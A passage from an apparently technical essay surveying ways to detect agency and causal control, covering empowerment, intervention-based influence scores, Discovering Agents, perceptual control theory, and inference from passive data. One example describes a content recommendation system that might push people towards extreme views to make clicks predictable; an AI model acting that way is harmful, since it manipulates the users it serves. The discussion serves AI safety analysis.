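Empowerment measures what an agent can do by what it can later perceive, so if the agent can't sense the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though the box weren't there. Klyubin and colleagues defend this choice with the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one also counts the feeling in the hands. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, the patient will never know about this control. Measuring empowerment this way is sensible when designing an agent that has to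 learn from its own experience. An outside observer looking for causal handles should instead measure the effect on the surroundings, as Tsiokos does, because the agent can move the box even if it can't sense it.

### Sequences of actions

Some control only appears over several steps, so a test that changes one action at a time can miss it. Tsiokos simulated an agent that moves left or right around a ring. In one version, how far it moves depends on a phase that changes from step to step, and in the other it doesn't. Over one step, both versions had a median empowerment of 1.05 bits. Over two steps, the median was 1.66 bits with the phase and 1.12 bits without, because the order of the moves mattered. From one starting point, going right and then left led to a very different spread of final positions than going left and then right.

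Tsiokos counted only the sequences that fit within the agent's limited budget. In another version, where actions did not draw on a budget, the agent's moves went wrong less often at higher skill levels. Raising the skill from the lowest level to the highest increased median two-step empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher when actions are more reliable, even if the list of actions stays the same.

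The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened before it. This can matter in the heated room, where a controller that senses the heat loss before acting could send a full bit through the temperature alone. To send a 0, it would match the heater to the loss, which always gives 20 degrees. To send a 1, it would use the other setting, which gives 16 or 24. A working thermostat has this ability, but it always matches the heater to the loss and so sends only 0s.

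Klyubin and colleagues are clear that empowerment measures only what a system could do, which may differ from what it does. The same caution applies to the closed-loop version, whose best policy is used to score the situation and does not predict how any agent will behave. High empowerment therefore shows that a system has strong causal handles available, but not that it ever uses them for a purpose.

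### Effects in both directions

An agent also has to be affected by its surroundings, or it couldn't adjust what it does. LuValle and colleagues use interventions to measure influence in both directions. Most of their experiments used a ring of 210 cells, each on or off, with ten neighbouring cells as the candidate agent and the other 200 as its environment. The two groups followed different update rules. After 64 updates, a fair coin decided whether to flip one cell, and the researchers compared the next 32 steps with and without the flip. The cells followed fixed rules without noise, so the calculation was exact. A later cell carried one bit of information about the coin if the flip changed it, and zero if it didn't.

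They averaged the results into three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *Outward effect* (X) is the share of environment cells that change after a flip inside the agent, counting only the cells that the change has had time to reach.
- *Inward effect* (Y) is the same share for agent cells after a flip in the environment close to the boundary.
- *Internal retention* (S) is the share of agent cells that still differ in the last 16 steps after a flip inside the agent. For this score, the researchers overwrote the environment at every step with the values it had in the undisturbed run, so a change could not leave the agent and come back.

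The scores do not count separate bits of information. One coin toss supplies at most one bit, however many cells it changes.

LuValle and colleagues measured coupling as retention times the sum of the other two scores, S(X + Y), and direction as retention times their difference, S(X − Y). They tested 2,000 pairs of rules, each with 16 random starting patterns. The agent's outward effect was stronger in 36.25% of the pairs, and the environment's inward effect was stronger in 45%. The remaining 18.75% scored zero on direction, in every case because coupling was also zero.

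The 36.25% is not a count of agents, since nobody gave these cells a task and the environment was twenty times the size of the agent. When every cell on the ring followed rule 90, which combines the values of a cell's two neighbours, the coupling was 0.12, compared with an average of 0.02 for the 2,000 pairs. Changing the width of the agent could also reverse the direction.

A system that repairs damage will erase a flipped cell, so its retention score may be close to zero because it maintains itself well. LuValle and colleagues say that such erasure is not evidence against agency.

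Averaging can also make one-way contact look two-way. Suppose the agent affects the environment in only half of all situations, and the environment affects the agent in only the other half. Both average scores will be 0.5, although influence never runs both ways in the same situation.

This work also helps interpret the "interactional asymmetry" that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. An agent can be the source of an action without influencing the world more than the world influences it, so comparing outward and inward effects isn't enough to measure this asymmetry. A perfect regulator could have the highest possible outward effect, inward effect and retention, because it needs to sense every challenge as reliably as it responds. The measure of direction would then be zero.

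### What successful regulation requires

So far the measures have described effects without saying whether they do any good. LuValle and colleagues also prove that, for a certain kind of task, successful regulation is impossible without causal information. The task has four steps. The world presents a challenge W, the system stores something about it in a memory M, the memory influences an action Q, and the action produces a response R in the world. The system succeeds if R matches W. The theorem makes these assumptions:

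- The challenge is a fair coin toss that the background situation doesn't help to predict.
- Influence runs only along the chain from W to M to Q to R, so the challenge has no other route to the response.
- The noise at each link is independent, and no hidden common cause affects neighbouring variables in the chain.
- No fixed response succeeds more than half the time.

If the system fails with probability ε, and ε is below one half, then every link in the chain must carry at least

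$$1 - h(\varepsilon) \text{ bits}$$

where h(ε) is the uncertainty in a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The proof has two steps. A system that beats chance must produce responses that carry information about the challenge, and the amount has to be at least 1 − h(ε). Information can only be lost along a chain, never gained, so each link must carry at least as much as arrives at the end. To find the same figure by experiment, one has to set each variable to its different values as often as they occur during the task.

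An idealised thermostat that senses the heat loss directly fits this description. The heater has to match the loss, and the thermostat always achieves this, whereas a fixed setting would do so only half the time. Every link must therefore carry a full bit. The correlation between the heater and the room's temperature is still zero, because the thermostat uses the heater's effect to keep the temperature constant.

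The theorem's assumptions leave out many ways of staying alive. A tortoise's shell protects it without sensing anything, because the same response works against many attacks. Predictable challenges don't require sensing either, since a plant could open its flowers each morning using only an internal clock. LuValle and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out survival through dormancy or passive protection. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the scores from the ring of cells, which average over many single flips and involve no task.

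The converse of the theorem is false, so a high coupling score doesn't guarantee success. The corrective controller and the one that inverts its action both have a coupling score of 0.7579, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. The theorem requires only about 0.25 bits per link for the higher success rate, and every link in both controllers carries more than twice that. When LuValle and colleagues reduced the noise, the information increased in both controllers, but the corrective one improved and the inverting one got worse. Without noise, the corrective controller would always succeed and the inverting one would always fail. Raising the score a system needs to qualify as an agent therefore wouldn't separate the two.

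### Whether the information helps a system to persist

The two controllers differ only relative to a task that the researchers chose. To avoid choosing one, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, judge information by whether it helps a system to go on existing. They start with a system and an environment whose states are correlated, and let them run for a certain time. Then they scramble the correlation, leaving everything else about the starting point unchanged, and run them again. The difference in the system's *viability* at the end is the value of the information:

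$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

One approach measures viability by how low the uncertainty about the system's state is, on the grounds that a living thing can survive in only a small fraction of its possible states.

They give three informal examples. Moving rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has very little value. A hurricane needs energy from a warm sea, but for the next hour it would do about as well over a different patch of warm sea. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if it is moved to a random forest, because it can't find its stores.

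Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 or 2.32 bits, and moves towards it. It can eat food from an adjacent place, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places contains the food. By scrambling different parts of the information, they found that only 1.37 bits affected the agent's viability. Scrambling all of it lowered viability by 22.1 bits. When they made the agent move away from the food instead, the same 1.37 bits mattered, but the value of the information was −13.7 bits, because the agent did better without it.

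The causal scores for the two controllers lacked this sign. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the method to a simulated forager by adding noise to its sensor. Some of the information could be lost without reducing the forager's expected lifetime, but below a threshold, any further loss reduced it.

These tests break the link from the environment to the system, so they show whether sensing matters. To find handles, we need to break the link from the system to the environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this possibility and give the example of an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If we treat the person as the system and the device as the environment, the person's survival depends on information flowing from the person to the device.

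How well the method works depends on what counts as viability. Keeping the room at 20 degrees doesn't make a thermostat last longer, so by this standard its information about the heat loss has no value. If we instead count the steadiness of the room's temperature as viability, the information becomes valuable, because scrambling the match between the heater and the heat loss raises the uncertainty about the temperature from 0 to 1.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary of the system and the period of time. They suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the boundaries and periods that give the highest scores, but leave this for later work.

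LuValle and colleagues propose a similar comparison between an intact channel and a disrupted one, and warn that the disruption might injure the organism or cut off something it needs. Blinding a bird, for example, removes information, but the operation could kill the bird for reasons other than the lost information. Moving the bird to another forest is a cleaner test, provided the new forest has as much food.

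Kolchinsky and Wolpert also deliberately leave out how a system came to behave as it does. For example, a beetle that always crawls towards the dark might live in a house where the food happens to be in a dark cupboard. Scrambling the link between what it senses and where it goes would make it starve, so the information has a high value. But if someone moved the food into the light, the beetle would probably keep crawling into the cupboard.

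## Testing whether a system acts because of the effect

Moving the beetle's food into the light changes what crawling towards the dark achieves, so it tests whether the beetle crawls that way because of the effect. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues build on this kind of test and propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it senses.

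They contrast a firm with a rock. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it has a large effect on the flow of water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if customers became more sensitive to price. Someone who saw only one pipe and one market would miss this difference, because the rock's size and the firm's price would both fit perfectly.

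The definition applies only when the system can find out about the change. A firm that keeps its old price because it hasn't noticed its customers' new habits can still be an agent.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. A mouse that tries to go right can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when it is on the left:

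$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Trying to go left succeeds only 30% of the time. The table shows how these figures change when an experimenter alters the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
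| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

If the mouse wants cheese and learns about the change, it should switch to the left in the second and third rows. A mouse acting out of habit will keep going right. In the last row the two changes cancel out, so an experimenter who made both at once would see no change in behaviour even if the mouse wants cheese, and might conclude that it was acting out of habit.

Now suppose the experimenter hands the mouse cheese on 60% of trials, wherever it ends up. Its position no longer affects whether it eats, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it stops responding, we can infer that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

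### Changing a rule and changing a value

The slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are rules that govern what happens in every trial, not events in any one trial. Kenton and colleagues represent each rule with a *mechanism variable*, which describes how another variable depends on its causes. The mouse's attempted direction, its position and whether it gets cheese are *object-level* variables, and each has one mechanism variable. The mechanism variable for the attempted direction is the mouse's policy.

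An object-level intervention changes a value in a single trial after the mouse has settled into its habits, for example by moving the mouse to the left-hand square. This tests how the mouse's position affects its chance of getting cheese, but not whether the mouse uses that effect, because it had no opportunity to adapt. A mechanism intervention changes the rule in every trial so that the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter records the mouse's behaviour once it has settled. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same distinction to Mr Jones, who can adapt his watering to a new kind of grass but not to a one-off change in the lawn after he has settled on a policy.

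### From experiments to labels

Kenton and colleagues' method starts with *leave-one-out causal discovery*. To find out whether one variable directly influences another, the experimenter intervenes to hold all the remaining variables fixed, sets the first to different values, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. The experimenter tests every pair in both directions, including pairs with mechanism variables, so the six variables in the mouse example require 30 tests. Because everything else is fixed, the method also works when influence is circular, as when two firms' pricing rules each depend on the other's.

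For the mouse, these tests show the ordinary chain from attempted direction to position to cheese. They also show arrows running the opposite way, from the rules for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's policy, because the way cheese depends on position affects how the mouse chooses.

The next step is to separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. Call the two object-level variables W and V. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

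- V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything.

The experimenter has to cut off these effects with mechanism interventions, so that the agent can learn about the cuts.

The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy meets the first condition because nothing in the model depends on the cheese. To check the second, we can have a coin flip determine where the mouse slides, whatever direction it tries. The mouse's choice then has no effect on where it ends up, so it has no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. The arrow therefore meets the second condition too, and is terminal. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition, because the mouse ignores the ice once its own position has no effect on the cheese.

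If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, V is a *decision* and W is a *utility*, meaning something the agent cares about for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's attempted direction is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. If there are no arrows between mechanisms, there are no agents in the model.

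This test deals with the outside clock that Tsiokos warned about. The clock strongly affects the next state, but its rule would stay the same if its effects changed, so the method would not label it a decision.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method labels everything correctly if five assumptions hold:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and its decisions and utilities form a single connected group with no links to another agent's.
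2. Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, whatever rules the experimenter changes, and allows for other agents doing the same.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way that creates a terminal arrow.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, as long as the dependence is deterministic.

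The second, third and fourth assumptions protect against false positives. For instance, if an agent switched at random between equally good policies, it might happen to switch just after the experimenter changed an irrelevant rule, and the method could label that rule's variable a utility. The fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt in the way the method detects, prevents other variables from being labelled decisions, but it comes close to assuming the answer. A species of moth might evolve darker wings when the trees darken, because birds eat the moths that stand out. If each experiment lasted enough generations, the method would label wing colour a decision and survival a utility. One could call this a false positive or accept that evolution is a kind of agent.

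Under milder conditions, the method still finds an agent's decisions but may also identify false ones. These conditions require the model to include either the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and whichever it includes must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and give two cases where it fails. In one, a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The method assigns both parties' decisions to a single agent because all the decisions serve the same utility.

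In the other case, the method misses an agent. Suppose Ann decides which of two jobs to pay Ben for, and Ben chooses a job without seeing what she has decided. Ann cares only about which job he does. Her decision affects Ben's pay but doesn't directly affect which job he does, so she can influence his choice only by having a policy that he knows about. The method finds Ben's decision but treats Ann's as a chance event.

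### The labels depend on the model

The choice of variables also affects the result. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
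| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each row reasonably describes the same events, but the second is a problem for anyone searching an unlabelled table for causal handles. If nobody recorded the variable that the agent set, the searcher will apply the label "decision" to a later variable in the chain.

The number of agents identified can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning software, an *actor* chooses actions on the advice of a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's advice fixed. The actor doesn't change its behavior, because it only follows the advice. If the critic's rule is instead free to vary, the critic does respond to the change. The method therefore identifies two agents, whereas a coarser model without the critic contains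 only one, which pursues reward. An analyst who drew the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the world.

The most practical example in the paper is a content recommendation system, which might push people towards extreme views because that would make their clicks easier to predict. Earlier work had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, and had judged this design safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that its safety depends on where the user model comes from, which the ordinary causal diagram does not show. If developers build the model from past click data, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions will change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the method takes as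 a sign that it is using that influence.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat will still turn the heater on, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

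They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the system that includes training is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because nothing updates it any more.

This seems right about where the adaptation happens, but the result can be awkward. The thermostat is the source of the heater's setting today, but the adaptation that explains its rule happened in a workshop years ago. Effect and source would therefore point to the thermostat, while use would point to its designers.

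In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that people would have evolved different reflexes in a different kind of world, so a reflex can be traced to a decision by evolution, and that the same goes for the ant. Everitt also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which can adapt without relying again on the process that made them. This category would include humans but probably not the ant.

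This narrower category fits the ordinary meaning of "agent" better, but it is hard to apply to software that learns while it runs. A trained network whose weights never change might work out within a few moves that somebody has reversed its controls, and then compensate. Its policy has stayed the same if "policy" means the complete rule from everything it has sensed to what it does next, but has changed if "policy" means the way it currently responds to each situation. Whether the network qualifies therefore depends on which definition the analyst uses. MacDermott and colleagues seem to favour the second, more generous one, since they rank language models highly for adaptation partly because people can teach them some things in a prompt.

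### Disturbing a quantity to see if it moves back

An older way to look for purpose is the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which an experimenter disturbs a quantity and looks for whatever holds it steady. It comes from William Powers's perceptual control theory, according to which organisms act to keep what they perceive close to an internal target.

*Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) gives a set of simple equations for the control loop. If we measure everything in the same units, they reduce to

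$$O = G(R - Q), \qquad Q = O + D$$

Here Q is the controlled quantity, R its target, O the system's output and D the disturbance. G is the gain, or how strongly the system responds to an error. Solving for Q gives

$$Q = \frac{GR + D}{1 + G}$$

With a gain of 99, a disturbance of 10 units moves Q by only 0.1, because the output moves by 9.9 in the opposite direction. If the system weren't controlling Q, Q would move by the full 10. Resistance alone doesn't show control, since a marble in a bowl also rolls back when someone pushes it.

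The test can also separate two quantities that usually change together. Suppose a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target on a screen. The person might be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target or the angle of the line joining them. If the experimenter moves the cursor and target further apart horizontally, the same vertical distance gives a different angle, so the experimenter can see which quantity better explains the person's movements. The Psychologist, a British magazine, lists this way of identifying what a person controls among the theory's main predictions.

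A thermostat passes Powers's test but fails Kenton and colleagues' test. Powers's test changes only the weather, whereas theirs changes what the heater does. But some changes to the heater's effect wouldn't distinguish a thermostat from an agent. If we halve the effect of the output in the equations, the output roughly doubles, from 9.9 units to 19.6, and Q moves by only about 0.2. The system has compensated for a weaker heater without changing its rule. If we reverse the effect of the output, each correction increases the error until the output reaches its limit. So to find out whether a policy adapts, the experimenter needs to make a change that the existing policy can't handle.

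### Interventions on trained agents

Two years before Kenton and colleagues, another DeepMind team, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), used interventions to find out why trained software agents behaved as they did. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, they placed agents in simple grid worlds, changed one thing at a time, and recorded what happened.

In one experiment, an agent had to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. The floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent A trained only in mazes like these, while agent B trained with every combination of floor type and pill position. The table gives the probability that each agent went left, first in ordinary mazes and then after the researchers set one feature independently of the other.

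| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |

In the ordinary mazes, the two agents looked equally good at finding the pill. But when the researchers moved the pill, agent A did little better than chance, because it was following the floor type. When they set the floor type instead, agent A's choice matched it almost every time, while agent B's matched it close to half the time.

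These are object-level interventions on frozen policies, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition neither trained agent would count as an agent by itself. The experiment still provides evidence about whether the trained agents acted because of the effect. Agent A's left turn was a causal handle on the reward, but the reward's location did not guide the turn.

In another experiment, an agent saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end depending on the cue. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without a memory was walking along one side of the corridor and using its position as a reminder. When they pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, the agent with a memory still turned the correct way 99.6%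 of the time. The agent without one did so only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other. It had been using its choice of side, an easily missed handle, to keep track of the cue.

Déletang and colleagues also tested a blue agent and a red agent that each stepped left or right at the same moment. One chose at random and the other copied it, except that it moved at random 10% of the time. The joint pattern of moves is the same whichever agent leads, so observation alone leaves each with a 50% probability of being the leader. The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82%. If blue also stepped left, it fell to 36%, since a leader choosing at random would have gone left half the time. A single forced move is therefore weak evidence, but if blue followed red on five forced moves in a row, the probability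 would fall to around 5%.

### Judging from behaviour alone

Could we skip the interventions and simply ask whether a goal is the best explanation of what a system does? Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a test of this kind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps to predict it. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The test starts with even odds and compares how well the two families of descriptions predict the record:

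$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{record} \mid \text{device})}$$

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looks strongly like an agent, because describing it as a device would take a vast list of numbers, while its goal can be described as winning.

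Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and each possible device determined the next move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle.

| Behaviour | Better description | Times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
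| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, partly because the blue balloon was hard to reach, so a long series of mostly sensible moves was unlikely to be an accident.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. A very simple system may have too few possible behaviours for the test to work. If a mouse only ever makes one choice between left and right, "go right" is already as short as any description of its goal. The test also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify an accidental success like the rock as an agent. If the pipe never changes, a rock that fits behaves the same as a plug that would adjust.

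The second objection is more serious, but its force depends on how varied the record is. If the triangle had met many different arrangements of walls and balloons, a fixed habit would have failed in some of them, so natural variation can sometimes replace an experiment. Even then, the test relies on causal assumptions, so it can help decide whether a known handle serves a purpose but doesn't identify the handle. To work out which moves are best for reaching a balloon, Orseau and colleagues had to know what each move does, and they assumed from the start that they knew which variables were the system's inputs and outputs.

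The method's result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. Treating the triangle as an agent explained this much better than treating it as a device if the observer allowed for changes of mind, but the device explanation was better otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the probability that a system is an agent as subjective.

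The two approaches disagree most clearly about AlphaGo's network. Orseau and colleagues treat it as strongly agent-like because the goal of winning predicts its moves well. Kenton and colleagues would not count the frozen network as an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if somebody changed the rules so that the winner lost. I would trust the first test to predict the next move in an ordinary game, and the second to predict what happens when the rules change.

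### Agency by degrees

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer, so a mouse that slightly changes its habits when the cheese moves gets the same label as one that adapts perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well its new behaviour works, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on. Speed could distinguish a person who puts on a coat from a species that grows thicker fur over many generations.

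Some of the same researchers later developed a numerical score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the earlier method also requires somebody to label the mechanism variables by hand. Their score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a choice between two options, a mouse that can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time scores

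$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for two options. Similarly, LuValle and colleagues' two controllers had equal causal scores but opposite results. But the score is zero if the system's choices can't affect the goal.

But the score no longer tests whether the policy would adapt. If an analyst treats the rock's size as a choice among several sizes, and only one size blocks the pipe, the rock gets the highest possible score. Including pipes of different widths would lower the score. The graded score therefore brings back the problem that Kenton and colleagues found in Orseau's test.

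Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so the mouse's behaviour looks the same whether it wants cheese or not. This is a fair objection to a score based on actual behaviour, but an experimenter can put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does.

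Their point about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Offering it bread would help separate these goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. That makes goals hard to measure, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about how each mouse would respond to a change.

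*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition as the basis for what it calls functional agency, but also requires the system to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This would exclude evolution, which adapts without representing anything, so the moth's wing colour would not count as a decision. However, behaviour alone may no longer show whether a system qualifies, since we would have to know something about what goes on inside it.

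### Rules that nobody can set

Carey's main criticism was that somebody must divide the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms before using the method. Physical systems don't come with these labels. A more serious worry is that the modeller may have invented some of the mechanisms. If nobody can set a supposed rule, and we know of it only through the behaviour it is meant to explain, we could describe it in almost any way we liked. *Discovering Agents* itself advises that it should be clear how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms.

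Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural way to divide the variables, as an appendix to the paper shows. Take a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The payout rule affects the first payout, which affects how the gambler chooses next time. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the model, it has a direct arrow from the payout rule to the gambler's later policy. The mechanism variables then describe lasting patterns that we can measure over many rounds, and changing one means changing it in every round.

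This answer works well for slot machines and mice, but less well for decisions that happen only once, such as whether a country goes to war. It also assumes that policies change slowly compared with single events. A person can abandon a policy after one piece of news, and then it is harder to distinguish a value from a rule.

Another commenter, Algon, asked how much computation the method would need. Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, and suggested grouping variables if there were too many. Kenton expected that grouping could change the number of agents but would not usually hide the presence of agency, though there were no results to confirm this.

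The square is only the number of pairs to test, so it understates the work. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the algorithm as written must try every combination of values of the others. With 20 two-valued variables there are 380 ordered pairs, and each could require 262,144 settings of the remaining 18. Methods that make stronger assumptions could need far fewer experiments, and a simulation can run many experiments quickly, but an exhaustive search is unrealistic for an animal or a company.

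Everitt thought the work was valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, since we can understand what would make the rock an agent without ever widening the pipe. But the definition is less useful to someone with a table of unlabelled records, who would need a short list of candidate action variables before trying any of these experiments.

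## What can be learned from passive data

Experiments on a company or a wild animal can be slow, expensive or impossible, while records of its behavior may be plentiful. There is also a good argument that experiments are unnecessary in principle. An intervention is useful because it separates a variable from everything else that affects the outcome. If this sometimes happens by accident as a system runs normally, a deliberate experiment would only repeat one already in the records.

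### A thermostat that makes mistakes

The perfect thermostat left no accidents of this kind, because it matched the heater to the heat loss every day. Suppose instead that it picks the wrong one of its two settings 10% of the time, at random. Its records then contain four kinds of day:

| Heat loss | Heater setting | Share of days | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 5% | 24 |
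| 6 | 2 | 5% | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 45% | 20 |

If we compare days with the same heat loss, raising the heater from 2 to 6 goes with a rise in room temperature from 20 to 24 degrees on mild days and from 16 to 20 on cold ones. Both are rises of 4 degrees, which is what an experimenter would find by setting the heater by hand. If we ignore heat loss, the room averages 19.6 degrees when the heater is at 2 and 20.4 when it is at 6. This difference of 0.8 degrees is only a fifth of the heater's true effect, because the high setting mostly occurs on cold days.

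In general, we make the comparison separately for each value of the common causes, then average the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. This is the earlier formula for P(E | do(A = a)), except that the common causes are now columns in the table, so we can estimate every term by counting.

The method works only if the table includes enough of the common causes of the action and the outcome to explain any association between the two that the action's own effect doesn't produce. The data must also have *full support*, which means that the system takes each action at least some of the time in every situation.

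Perfect control violates the second condition. If the heater is never at 6 on a mild day, we cannot learn from the record what would happen if it were, however long the record is. Rare mistakes are also a problem when the record is short. With a 10% error rate, there is about a 35% chance that the heater will never be at 6 in ten mild days.

Leaving out the heat loss violates the first condition. The analyst then gets 0.8 degrees and cannot tell from the two remaining columns that this figure is wrong.

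It also matters that the mistakes are random. Suppose the thermostat makes mistakes only when somebody leaves the front door open, which cools the room by 3 degrees. The heater's effect would appear to be 1 degree on mild days and 7 on cold ones. The average would still be 4, but only by luck. Nobody could tell from the records that the mistakes had a cause unless the records included whether the door was open.

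To meet the first condition, it is enough to record everything the system responds to when it chooses its action, even if other things also affect the outcome. Any remaining variation in the action is then the system's own randomness, which works as well as random assignment by an experimenter. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (2025) uses similar reasoning for content recommendation software. If the recorded state blocks every indirect route between an action and the next state, we can calculate the action's effect from observational data.

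*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes a case where the condition fails. A program learns to drive from records of another driver. The records include the speeds and positions of nearby cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also reacted to. The light makes the driver brake and is also a sign of danger, so braking could look dangerous to the program.

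The case for passive data is therefore strongest for a software agent whose developers have logged everything it received. It is much weaker for an animal, because we seldom know everything it has noticed.

### Control that depends on the situation

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a practical detector along these lines. They begin with the observation that a robot arm can only move an object on a table when the object is within reach. They therefore measure influence separately in each situation s:

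$$C(s) = I(S'; A \mid S = s)$$

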